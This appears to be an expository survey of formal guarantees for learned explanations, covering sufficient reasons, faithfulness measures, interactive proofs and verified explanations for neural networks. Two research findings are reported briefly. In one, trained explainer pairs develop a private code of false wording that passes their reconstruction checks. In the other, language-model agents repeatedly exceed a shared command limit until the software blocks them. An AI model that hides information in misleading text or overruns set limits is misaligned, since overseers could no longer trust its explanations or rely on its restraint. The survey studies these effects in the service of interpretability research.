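# Formal guarantees for learned explanations in multi-agent systems

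## What is a learned explanation, and what would a guarantee for it say?

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why a system produced its output. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, a second program might identify the applicant's income as the factor that weighed most. The procedure that produces the explanation is called the *explainer*. Many explainers are fixed algorithms. To explain a decision tree's output, a program can list the tests on the path from the root to the leaf the input reached, and anyone who reruns the program gets the same list. Other explainers are trained models, and their outputs are *learned explanations*. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters that determine how these models get from a decision to its explanation.

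In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about a target model, such as which words of an input its answer depended on. They obtained the correct answers by deleting some words, running the target model again and recording whether its answer changed. They used experiments because a language model that is simply asked to explain itself often produces plausible text that may have no connection with the computation behind its answer.

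Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to produce explanations without such experiments. The first model turns an activation (the list of numbers that a network holds at some intermediate point) into a few paragraphs of English, and the second turns the English back into numbers. Training rewards the pair when these numbers match the original, and the reward does not measure whether the text is faithful. The explanations are often informative, but some contain plainly false claims, such as the name of a particular king when the input mentioned only his dynasty.

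A *guarantee* is a proved statement that an explanation has a stated property under stated assumptions. The proof can start from the code if the explainer is a fixed algorithm, but must start elsewhere if the explainer is trained. It might then rely on a check that somebody runs on each explanation, or on the incentives the explainer was trained under, together with measurements of its performance.

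### Teams that need explaining and teams that explain

An explanation can involve several agents in two different ways. In one, a team of agents is what needs explaining. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, describe three robots that learned from rewards to put out a fire, clear an obstacle and rescue a victim. Such a team follows a *joint policy*, a rule that maps the situation of all agents to their combined actions, or to probabilities over those actions. A person who sees the robots' plan might ask why robots I and II do not remove the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone, and a good answer must mention more than one robot.

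In many teams, no agent can observe the whole situation, a condition called *partial observation*. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) treats the joint policy of such a team as a set of local policies, one per agent, each of which selects actions based on that agent's own past observations and actions. For example, a robot behind a wall cannot see whether a fire is out, so the fire itself cannot be the reason for its next move. The reason has to be something in the robot's own record that tends to accompany the fire.

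A much smaller team is enough to show how quickly explanations get into difficulty. Three agents guard a building. Each monitors its own sensor and either signals or stays silent; write a1, a2 and a3 for the three signals, with 1 for a signal and 0 for silence. The alarm sounds by the rule

(a1 AND a2) OR a3.

Agents 1 and 2 might have cheap smoke detectors, so the designers wanted both to signal before the alarm sounds. Agent 3 might have a heat camera that they trusted on its own. The alarm then sounds for five of the eight combinations of signals: the four in which agent 3 signals, and the one in which only agents 1 and 2 signal.

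One night all three agents signal, and the explainer reports "agent 3 raised it". The report is true in the sense that a3 = 1 is enough to sound the alarm, whatever the other two do. But it omits that agents 1 and 2 would have sounded the alarm without agent 3. If an engineer suspects a false alarm and disconnects agent 3, the alarm will keep ringing. On another night only agent 3 signals, and the explainer gives the same report, but this time disconnecting agent 3 stops the alarm.

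An explanation can also miss how the system works internally. Suppose the alarm's software tests a1 AND a2 first and, if both are 1, never reads a3. On the first night, the sentence would then match the system's behavior but misdescribe how the system computed its output.

In the other setting, the agents produce the explanation, and what they explain may be a single answer from a single classifier. For example, a trained explainer selects part of an image, and a trained predictor has to name the image's class from that part alone. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2024) adds an adversary, an agent whose task is to select parts that mislead the predictor. The pair of models that translates activations into English and back also belongs in this setting. The question here is whether training the agents with or against one another forces the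 explainer to select something informative, not which agent was responsible for what.

### Faithful, correct and convincing

*Faithfulness* is agreement between an explanation and the system it explains. An explanation can agree with how the system behaves or with how it computes, and the alarm software example shows the difference. *Answer correctness* is whether the system's output is true. *Plausibility* is how well an explanation convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it this way regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation faithful.

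Any one of these can hold without the other two. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) imagine a classifier that takes a photograph of a landscape and returns its biome, with "contains a zebra" as the explanation for "savannah". To extend their example, suppose the classifier returns "savannah" whenever the picture carries a certain photographer's watermark. For a watermarked picture of a zebra in a city zoo, the output "savannah" is wrong. The explanation "it carries the watermark" would be faithful, but nobody would accept a watermark as evidence of a biome. The explanation "contains a zebra" would be convincing, but the classifier didn't rely on the zebra. For a watermarked picture of a real savannah, the output is correct even if the explainer points to a blank corner of the sky, which the classifier didn't rely on and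 which wouldn't persuade anyone.

People are poor judges of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate this with an invented system that explains a text classifier's answers by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but every highlight misrepresents what the classifier relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor users' success at a task can test faithfulness.

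An argument can also support an answer without claiming anything about how the system reached it. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) call this justification, meaning reasons to accept a decision that need not be connected to the logic that produced it. A mathematical proof is a justification in this sense, because it can establish that an answer is correct without showing whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached it.

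Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies with different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Two ways to get a proof

Computer scientists have long used *interactive proofs* to check claims from a source they do not trust. A powerful *prover* exchanges messages with a *verifier*, which has limited computing time and can make random choices, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two networks of dots and lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the dots turns one network into the other. The verifier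 secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it started from. If the claim is true, a strong enough prover can always tell. If it is false, the shuffled copy could have come from either network, so the prover has to guess, and its chance of guessing right in twenty rounds running is about one in a million.

*Completeness* means that the verifier accepts honest evidence for true claims, up to a stated error, which is zero in this example. *Soundness* means that no prover can lead the verifier to accept a false claim, again up to a stated error, here 1/2 to the power of the number of rounds. Soundness demands nothing of the prover. That makes interactive proofs attractive for trained systems, since the prover can be a neural network that nobody understands as long as the verifier is sound. (Some papers on explanations use "completeness" in an unrelated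 sense, for an explanation that names every cause the question called for. *Coverage* is a safer word for that.)

In *model checking*, an engineer writes a model of the system and states a property in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. An algorithm then checks the property against the model, without any conversation. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) surveys the version for systems with random behaviour. For the alarm team, the property could be "the alarm never sounds while agent 3 is silent". The algorithm has only eight combinations of signals to check, and the property fails in one of them, where agents 1 and 2 signal, agent 3 does not, and the alarm sounds.

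Trained teams have far too many situations for that. Boggess and colleagues therefore build an *abstraction*, a smaller model in which each state stands for many situations. For their robots, a state records only which robot has completed which task. They express the question of whether the team can put out the fire before clearing the obstacle as a formula, which holds if some path through the abstraction completes the tasks in that order with a probability above zero. The checker searches the whole abstraction, but the abstraction is built from sampled runs of the team and omits any behaviour that never appeared in them. The real team may therefore be capable of a behaviour even if the checker finds no path for it.

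### The five parts of a guarantee

To judge the value of a theorem about explanations, a reader needs to know what is being explained, which property is claimed, which cases the claim covers, what assumptions it depends on, and what evidence there is that those assumptions hold for the system in question.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, prove a modest theorem whose object, property, range, assumptions and evidence are easy to identify. They run a trained team under partial observation and record which tasks each agent completes, and in what order. A fixed algorithm then draws a diagram of the tasks, with arrows for the order. The object is that single recorded run. The property is that every path through the diagram is consistent with the order in which each agent completed its tasks, and that each agent's full sequence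 of tasks appears along some path. The range is every such run. The theorem assumes that agents finish a shared task at the same moment and that rewards and changes of state show when a task is done. One can inspect the simulator for evidence that these assumptions hold. The theorem does not cover the joint policy, because a second run of the same team may yield a different diagram. It therefore does not justify reading the diagram as a forecast.

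It is easy to misread which inputs a guarantee covers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob has heard that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that figure is an average and doesn't tell him whether this answer is correct. Suppose the model can also prove its answers to a sound verifier. Soundness holds for every input and against every prover, so whatever Bob asks, the verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability. How often the model produces a correct answer with an acceptable proof is still an average, so Bob may get no proof for his question. The guarantee also covers only the correctness of the answer, not how the model arrived at it.

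An average also depends on the population of cases it is taken over. In the alarm team, there is an alarm in every combination where agent 3 signalled, and in three of the four where agent 1 signalled. "Agent 1 signalled" therefore goes with an alarm 75% of the time if all four are equally likely, but much less often in a building where agents 2 and 3 seldom signal. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which is a reasonable simplification in North America but a poor one in Australia.

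Some guarantees hold only at an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are at an equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. In a leader-follower game, one agent commits first, and at equilibrium the followers respond optimally to it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) briefly describes work on prover-verifier games, which studies when the equilibria of a game between provers and verifiers correspond to valid proof systems. Such a result applies to trained networks only if training gets them to the equilibrium. Wäldchen and colleagues add that for many classification problems, no strategy is perfectly complete and sound when the explanation must stay below a certain size.

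Evidence for a theorem's assumptions has to come from outside the theorem, and it is hardest to get for trained systems. Interactive proofs, for example, assume a competent verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that a language model acting as the verifier can reject good arguments and accept flawed ones when the questions are near the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the accuracy of its verdicts fell to near chance.

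Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that for the method that turns activations into English and back, a good reconstruction likewise does not guarantee a true description, because a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this by changing single claims in the explanations to false ones. For a released explainer of this kind, the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. This is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that the reconstruction depends on.

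Dingeto also trained pairs of small models on synthetic texts whose true content was available for comparison. The pairs in all five standard runs passed on their own reconstruction scores, but each developed a private code, false wording that the second model relied on to recover the numbers. When an independently trained model replaced the second model, the rate at which reconstruction depended on the coded wording fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while the dependence on true claims remained.

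## Which formal properties make an explanation faithful?

Before anyone can prove that an explanation is faithful, somebody has to write down what agreement with the system means. The strictest definition comes from logic and suits any system whose output f depends on a fixed list of inputs. A *sufficient reason* is a set of input facts that fixes the output whatever the remaining inputs are. If v is the actual input and S is the set of inputs that the explanation names, the condition is

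f(x) = f(v) for every x that agrees with v on S.

The complete list of inputs always fixes the output, so a useful definition also needs *minimality*, which means that if any one fact is left out, the rest no longer fix the output. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, make minimality part of the definition and prove that every decision has at least one such reason.

In the state (1,1,1), where all three agents signal, the alarm team has two minimal sufficient reasons, {a3 = 1} and {a1 = 1, a2 = 1}. Neither signal in the pair is enough alone, because the other two agents' signals could both be 0 and the alarm would stay silent. In the state (1,1,0), {a1 = 1, a2 = 1} is the only minimal sufficient reason.

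An engineer who wants to stop the alarm needs to know which signals have *counterfactual necessity*, meaning that changing one of them alone would change the output. Darwiche and Hirth prove that any signal that belongs to every minimal sufficient reason has this property. In (1,1,0), a1 and a2 both have it, so disconnecting either agent silences the alarm. In (1,1,1), the two minimal sufficient reasons share no signal, and disconnecting a single agent does not silence the alarm. Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only where a decision has exactly one minimal sufficient reason. By their rule, "the alarm sounded because agent 3 signalled" is wrong in (1,1,1), although agent 3's signal was enough to trigger the alarm.

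Necessity in this sense applies only to changing one variable at a time. For example, a rule might accept whenever Z is true and X and Y have the same value. If all three are true, each is necessary, but changing X and Y together does not change the decision.

The table adds a state in which the alarm is silent, since silence can need explaining too.

| State | Alarm | Minimal sufficient reasons | Smallest sets of signals whose change reverses the output |
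|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | sounds | {a1 = 1, a2 = 1} and {a3 = 1} | {a1, a3} and {a2, a3} |
| (1,1,0) | sounds | {a1 = 1, a2 = 1} | {a1} and {a2} |
| (1,0,0) | silent | {a2 = 0, a3 = 0} | {a2} and {a3} |

The last two columns determine each other. Every reversing set shares at least one signal with every sufficient reason, and is as small as it can be while doing so; the same holds the other way round. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, whose running example happens to be the alarm rule, use this duality to compute one kind of explanation from the other. A college application in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) shows it at a larger size. The rejection has two sufficient reasons: a failed interview with a failed essay, or a failed interview with a low test score and a medium grade average. The reversing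 sets are the interview alone, the essay with the test score, and the essay with the grade average. (That paper calls the reversing sets "necessary reasons", a term Darwiche and Hirth reserve for a sufficient reason that has no rivals.)

When inputs can take many values, a reversing set guarantees only that some new values would change the output. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define a stronger explanation, which specifies both the new values and the old values that must stay. In the silent state (1,0,0), for example, "if agent 3 signals, the alarm sounds" holds whatever the other agents do, but "if agent 2 signals, the alarm sounds" holds only as long as agent 1 keeps signalling.

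### Measuring how often an explanation holds

A single exception, however rare, disqualifies a sufficient reason. Finding a minimal sufficient reason can also take too much computation for large trained models. Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no condition with two probabilities. Let e(x) be the explanation given for case x, and let x′ be a random case from the population in which people will use the system.

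consistency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ]

sufficiency at x = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is also true of x′ ]

Averaging each measure over all x gives a global figure. If there are finitely many inputs and all of them can occur, an explanation has a sufficiency of 1 at x exactly when it is a sufficient reason, though perhaps not a minimal one.

Consistency and sufficiency can give the same explainer different scores. Suppose an explainer for the alarm team reports "agent 1 signalled" in (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), "agent 3 signalled" in the other three states with an alarm, and "agent 3 was silent" in the three states without one. If all eight states are equally likely, consistency is a perfect 1, because each report is given with only one outcome. Sufficiency is only 0.84, because agent 1 also signals in (1,0,0), where there is no alarm, and agent 3 is also silent in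 (1,1,0), where there is one. Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency equals the accuracy of a listener who hears only the explanation and guesses the output at random, in proportion to how often each output goes with that explanation. An explainer could therefore score well on consistency by using an arbitrary code.

An *anchor* explains a case with a rule, such as "education at most 9 years and no capital gains", that defines a box around the case. Anchors are usually judged by their *precision*, the probability that a random case inside the box has the same class as the case explained. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that local sufficiency equals this precision and that global sufficiency equals its average. Consistency has no such link to precision, because it involves only cases for which the explainer chose the same box.

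Anyone can estimate both measures without knowing how the explainer works, which makes them usable for learned explanations. Draw n cases. For each one, find the other cases in the sample that its explanation applies to (for consistency, those with the same explanation) and record what share of them have the same output. A case without any such companion scores zero. The mean of the n scores is the estimate, and its expected squared error is at most

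4/n + ( Σ p(π) · exp(−(n − 1) · q(π)) )²

The sum runs over all explanations π, where p(π) is the share of cases that receive π and q(π) is the share π applies to, except for consistency, where q(π) = p(π). The second term comes from explanations that appear too rarely in the sample to compare with anything. For an explainer with K explanations, K · (12/ε) · log(3/ε) cases are enough to keep the expected squared error below ε. With 64 explanations and ε = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, that is about 440,000 cases. The bound is very conservative. In the paper's experiments, a handful of cases sufficed for a decision tree with 64 leaves, though a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 cases for the estimate to reach 0.9, when the true value was 1.

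Consistency and sufficiency can't be estimated from samples if explanations never repeat. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that, with probability 1, give identical explanations on every finite sample, although one scores 1 on both measures and the other 0.5. The same problem arises in practice for an explainer that highlights every word of a film review. Its true scores are 1, because the whole text determines the classifier's answer, but its estimated scores were 0. An explainer that highlighted the word with the largest weight in the classifier scored about 0.7 on both measures, and one that always highlighted the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. Anchors involve a trade-off between sufficiency and how often explanations repeat. For one record in a census dataset, raising the required precision from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the estimated sufficiency from 0.95 to 0.98 but reduced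 the number of test records with the same anchor from 2,364 to 53.

The user gets an estimate of an average, with bounded error, for one classifier-explainer pair and one population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two populations with different shares of high earners, the method with the best consistency was anchors in one and a different method in the other.

### Naming every cause

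Neither measure detects omissions. In (1,1,1), "agent 3 signalled" has a sufficiency of 1 but leaves out the other pair. In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) sets further requirements for software that schedules satellite photographs. The scheduler is an optimisation program with explicit constraints, such as storage limits and contact times with ground stations. To explain why the scheduler rejected an order, Khan's method forces the order into the schedule, which makes the problem unsolvable. The method then deletes constraints one by one, keeping a constraint only if the problem becomes solvable without it. The remaining constraints are the explanation, which Khan calls a certificate.

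Khan requires *soundness*, which here is a property of the explanation, not of a verifier. The cited constraints must be in the model, they must together rule out the order, and each must be needed to rule it out. Minimality means that no smaller subset of these constraints would rule out the order. Khan also asks that the explanation cover all the necessary conditions, and calls this completeness.

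In the test case, three satellites could send data only to a station on Svalbard. Two of them never pass within reach of it. The third does, but it had 1.6 GB of free storage and each photograph needed 1.8 GB. An order that either kind of satellite could otherwise have photographed therefore failed for two reasons together, the missing contact and the lack of storage. As with the silent alarm in (1,0,0), fixing either problem would have been enough.

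Seven of ten orders were impossible to schedule. Their certificates cited 15 constraints, all of which passed the soundness checks, and corrections based on the certificates made all seven orders schedulable. Eight runs with different random seeds produced identical certificates. Khan compared them with a simpler explainer that inspects the finished schedule and reports what blocks the most promising satellite pass. The simpler explainer cited an irrelevant constraint in two of the seven cases, and in all three cases with two causes it reported only the missing contact.

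That last failure is milder than it looks, because adding a ground contact would have rescued those three orders. The simpler explainer had therefore found a valid reversing set, but not a sufficient reason, so an operator who could more easily have freed some storage would never have learned of that option. Khan's coverage also has a gap. If two separate sets of constraints each rule an order out, as in (1,1,1), the deletion procedure ends with only one of them, and repairing that one leaves the order ruled out. This did not happen in the test, which consisted of a single constructed case.

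The guarantee holds for every infeasible order because it follows from the deletion procedure. It applies to the constraint model, so any error in the model's storage figures would also appear in the certificate. The procedure cannot be used on a trained scheduler, which has no list of constraints to delete from.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Khan's certificate explains why no schedule could include the order, but not how the solver searched for one. Sufficient reasons and the measures of Dasgupta and colleagues also leave out how the model computes its outputs, because they depend only on which outputs go with which inputs. Faithfulness to this input-output relation is *behavioural*. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests it by checking whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

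An explanation is *mechanistically* faithful if it agrees with the computation itself. Comparing signals with alarms cannot distinguish the alarm software that tests a1 AND a2 first from a program that reads a3 first. An engineer could tell them apart by breaking the instruction that reads a3. In (1,1,1), the first program would still sound the alarm because it never reaches that instruction, and the second would crash. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes a related distinction between checking an explanation on naturally occurring data, which establishes only that it matches what people observe, and checking it on data from interventions, which can establish that it is causally faithful.

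Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, work out both notions for driving models that write down their reasoning before they steer. From the camera image o, the model produces a description of the scene (z1), a justification (z2), a decision such as "keep lane" (z3), and finally a path for the car (a). The reasoning is mechanistically faithful if the image can influence the path only through these steps. Formally, if someone overwrites step k with a different text z′, then

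Pr( a | do(z_k = z′), o, earlier steps ) = E[ Pr( a | z3 ) ],

where the average runs over the later steps that the model would generate from z′. Replace "keep lane" with "turn right", and the car has to turn right, even if the image shows a straight road.

Foutter and colleagues consider mechanistic faithfulness impractical to optimise directly, so they check whether five pairs agree in meaning: image and description, description and justification, justification and decision, path and decision, and path and justification. A trace passes if all five pairs agree. They prove that a mechanistically faithful model always passes, provided the judge of agreement never errs. The converse is false, because a model can choose a path directly from the image and still write a coherent explanation. The check can therefore provide evidence that a model is unfaithful, but it can't establish that the model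 is faithful.

Even the proved direction assumes that words keep their ordinary meaning, which the equation does not require. A car that always steered left after "turn right" would satisfy the equation, because the words would control its path, but it would fail the check. Trained systems can develop such private codes, as Dingeto's pairs of small models showed.

In practice the judge makes mistakes. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its balanced accuracy was 0.87. They then rewarded the driving model for traces the critic approved. On about 20,000 German road scenes, 61.4% of its traces were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, which had slightly lower path error. Gemini also graded this test, so part of the gain comes from matching Gemini's judgments. On 66 scenes with an artificial hazard,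 such as a falling cyclist, the new model both mentioned the hazard and responded to it in five, compared with three for the best existing model.

### When reasonable criteria disagree

Even behavioural tests can give different results for the same explanation. Two tests are common for explanations that pick out certain inputs. In the keeping test, a tester switches off all but the named inputs and checks whether the output remains. In the removal test, the tester switches off only the named inputs and checks whether the output disappears. For (1,1,1), the explanation "agent 3 signalled" passes the keeping test because agent 3 alone can sound the alarm, but it fails the removal test because the alarm still sounds without agent 3. For (1,1,0), "agent 1 signalled" fails the keeping test because agent 1 alone cannot sound the alarm, but it passes the removal test because switching off agent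 1 silences the alarm.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that faithfulness criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four inputs and a score of 20 when all are present. They add a third criterion, *infidelity*, for explanations that give each input a number. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score predicted from these numbers and the actual change. In this example, each change comes from removing a single input. The keeping and removal tests use the two inputs with the highest numbers.

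| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost when only these two remain (lower is better) | Score lost when these two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one test, and the one with perfect infidelity scores worst on the other two. This happens because inputs 3 and 4 are backups for each other. Removing either one loses at most 2 points and removing both loses 19, but this form of infidelity doesn't measure the effect of removing pairs.

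Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and found that the criteria differ in which altered inputs they compare, what counts as a favourable response, and how they combine the results. They argue that these differences are not measurement error. The explanation "Agent 3 signalled" can mean that the signal was enough to raise the alarm or that the alarm depended on it. The explanation does not settle which, so the people using it have to choose the meaning that fits their purpose.

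They illustrate this with the letters in which American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, a rule for dividing a total among contributors. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 points and recent inquiries add 2.5. The rule assigns 2 points each to credit history and card use, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use entry alone would remove all 4 points, and if that entry were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. Measuring each factor by the effect of correcting it also fails in some cases. When either of two faults is enough for a penalty, as with the alarm in (1,1,1), correcting only one changes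 nothing, so neither is counted as contributing.

A theorem that an explanation is "faithful" must state its criterion for faithfulness, because a proof under one criterion does not guarantee faithfulness under another.

### Why true explanations of agents may not add up

Teams pose a further difficulty, even if everyone agrees on the criterion, because a statement that is true of each agent separately can be false of the agents together. In (1,1,1), the alarm would still have sounded if any one of the three agents had been removed, but removing both agent 1 and agent 3 would have silenced it.

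Explanations of single agents can also leave out the rule that combines the agents' actions, which the team's explanation depends on. In (1,1,0), agents 1 and 2 signalled because they detected smoke, and agent 3 stayed silent because it measured no heat. The same three explanations would be true in a second building where any one signal sounds the alarm. But the minimal sufficient reason for the alarm in the first building is the pair of signals, while in the second building each of the two signals is a minimal sufficient reason by itself.

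*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a general result of this kind about actions. A decision maker can guarantee a valid action exactly when all the situations that fit its observations have some valid action in common. If k situations look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them, the best random strategy can guarantee a success rate of only 1/k. Choosing a team explanation is an action in this sense, so in the case of the two buildings an explainer can guarantee a success rate of only 1/2. A corollary is that discussion among the agents does not help unless someone brings in new information.

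In one of Heng's experiments, three language-model agents shared a limit of 20 commands. Each agent had good reasons for its own commands, but the team exceeded the limit in all five runs. When the agents could see the running count, the team still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. The overruns stopped only when the surrounding software refused the 21st command. Truthful explanations of every command could therefore still fail to explain why the team exceeded its limit.

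Agents' reasons can even combine to support an outcome that most of the agents reject. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a court of three judges who must find both a valid contract and a breach of it before they hold a defendant liable. Suppose one judge finds both, one finds only the contract and one finds only the breach. Each judge is consistent, and two of the three reject liability. But a majority finds a contract and a majority finds a breach, so an explanation of the verdict that reported the majority's view on each point would support holding the defendant liable.

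These cases leave out how the parts connect. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* combines explanations of components by following a diagram of the system's structure. For the alarm team, that structure is the rule (a1 AND a2) OR a3. Trained teams come without a written rule, and the agents' separate records may not be enough to reconstruct one. When the records don't show whether task B came before task C, Boggess and colleagues' explainer reports that B "may" need to be complete before the agents can do C.

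## How much computation and data does a guarantee need?

The alarm has three inputs, so anyone can check an explanation of it by going through at most eight cases. Trained teams have far more inputs. If five agents each make ten binary observations, such as whether a door is open, there are 2^50 joint inputs, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that evaluated the joint policy a billion times per second would take 13 days to try them all, and more than 36 years if there were a sixth agent.

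To check a sufficient reason, the computer has to vary only the inputs that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation names 20 of the 50 inputs, the other 30 have about a billion combinations, which take one second to check. If it names only five, the check takes nearly ten hours. People want short explanations, but those are the slowest to check this way. Searching for one takes much longer, because there are 2.1 million ways to choose five inputs out of 50, and checking them one after another would take over 2,300 years.

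### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Good algorithms avoid trying every case, and complexity theory studies how much computation this can save. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked this out for several questions about models with binary inputs.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear threshold models | Neural networks |
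|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| If certain inputs stay fixed, for how many of the possible cases is the output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams generalise decision trees. Boolean circuits, which consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, belong in the last column with neural networks, because a network can imitate these gates with few units. For example, a unit that outputs a1 + a2 − 1, or 0 if that is negative, is an AND gate.

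A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, which usually makes large instances practical. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly, such as a list of the inputs to change. In coNP, the "no" answers have such evidence. Checking a claimed sufficient reason is in coNP because a single counterexample refutes the claim, but a true claim may have no short proof. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Every known algorithm for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems takes exponential time on some instances. Solving a Σ₂ᵖ problem requires finding the right set, and checking each candidate set is itself a coNP problem. #P is the class of counting problems, which researchers believe to be harder still.

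These are statements about the hardest networks of each size. A particular trained network may be much easier.

Even approximating the smallest sufficient reason is computationally hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that, for a network with n inputs, finding a sufficient reason within a factor of almost √n of the smallest is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. If the explanation need only preserve the output with a given probability, coming within a factor of almost n of the smallest is NP-hard.

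Accepting a minimal set instead of the smallest one does help. A program can delete inputs one by one, as Khan's method does with constraints, using one check per input. The result depends on the order of the attempts. For the alarm in (1,1,1), a program that tries to delete a3 first ends with {a1 = 1, a2 = 1}, and one that tries to delete a1 first ends with {a3 = 1}.

This procedure works because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when inputs are added. Some popular tests of explanations lack that property, such as replacing all the unnamed inputs with values from one fixed reference case. Each test takes a single run of the model, but a set that passes can fail when inputs are added, so removing inputs one by one can miss smaller sets that pass. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that finding a minimal set remains NP-hard for neural networks even with one reference case.

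### Proofs for trained networks

Work on trained networks usually weakens the condition by requiring the explanation to fix the predicted class only while every remaining input stays within a distance ε of its actual value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε might be 0.01. The guarantee then covers every image in which the unnamed pixels each change by at most that much, but not an image in which somebody has painted over them. A checking program either proves that no permitted change alters the class, finds a change that does, or runs out of time.

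Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, sped up each check by running it on a smaller network. Their program merges units that behave alike and replaces the outputs with intervals that are sure to contain the original network's outputs. If the predicted class has the highest score even in the worst case within these intervals, it also has the highest score in the original network. If it doesn't, the program splits some of the merged units and repeats the check. For a network with 1,400 hidden units trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the average time per explanation fell from 208 to 122 seconds. For a network that classifies traffic signs, it fell from six and a half hours to just under three.

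All of these explanations came with a proof of sufficiency. Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchors and SIS, which rely on sampling. On the digits, 25% of the anchors and 22% of the SIS explanations were sufficient, compared with 3% and 0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. An anchor that fails this test may still have high precision.

Much of the remaining time is spent waiting, because the program must decide on each pixel before it can decide on the next. It can't test all pixels separately and drop every dispensable one, because some can be dropped individually but not together. In (1,1,1), for example, either agent 1 or agent 3 is dispensable, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds how much each pixel could contribute to a change of class, and drops a whole batch if the bounds together stay below the network's margin.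 For one traffic-sign network this took 7.4 seconds, compared with 185 for the best earlier method, and the explanations averaged 322 pixels instead of 338. The bounds are pessimistic, so the sets of remaining pixels are sufficient but may not be minimal. On another of the four networks, the sets were larger than those of the earlier method.

For bigger networks, the checks often time out. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) used a digit classifier with about 230,000 nonlinear units and allowed 60 seconds per check. The usual procedure took four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels on average, but it found no counterexamples, so it didn't show that any of those pixels were needed. The paper's own procedure took 74 minutes. On average, it proved 327 pixels irrelevant, found a counterexample for 207 and left 249 undecided. These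 averages come from only three images.

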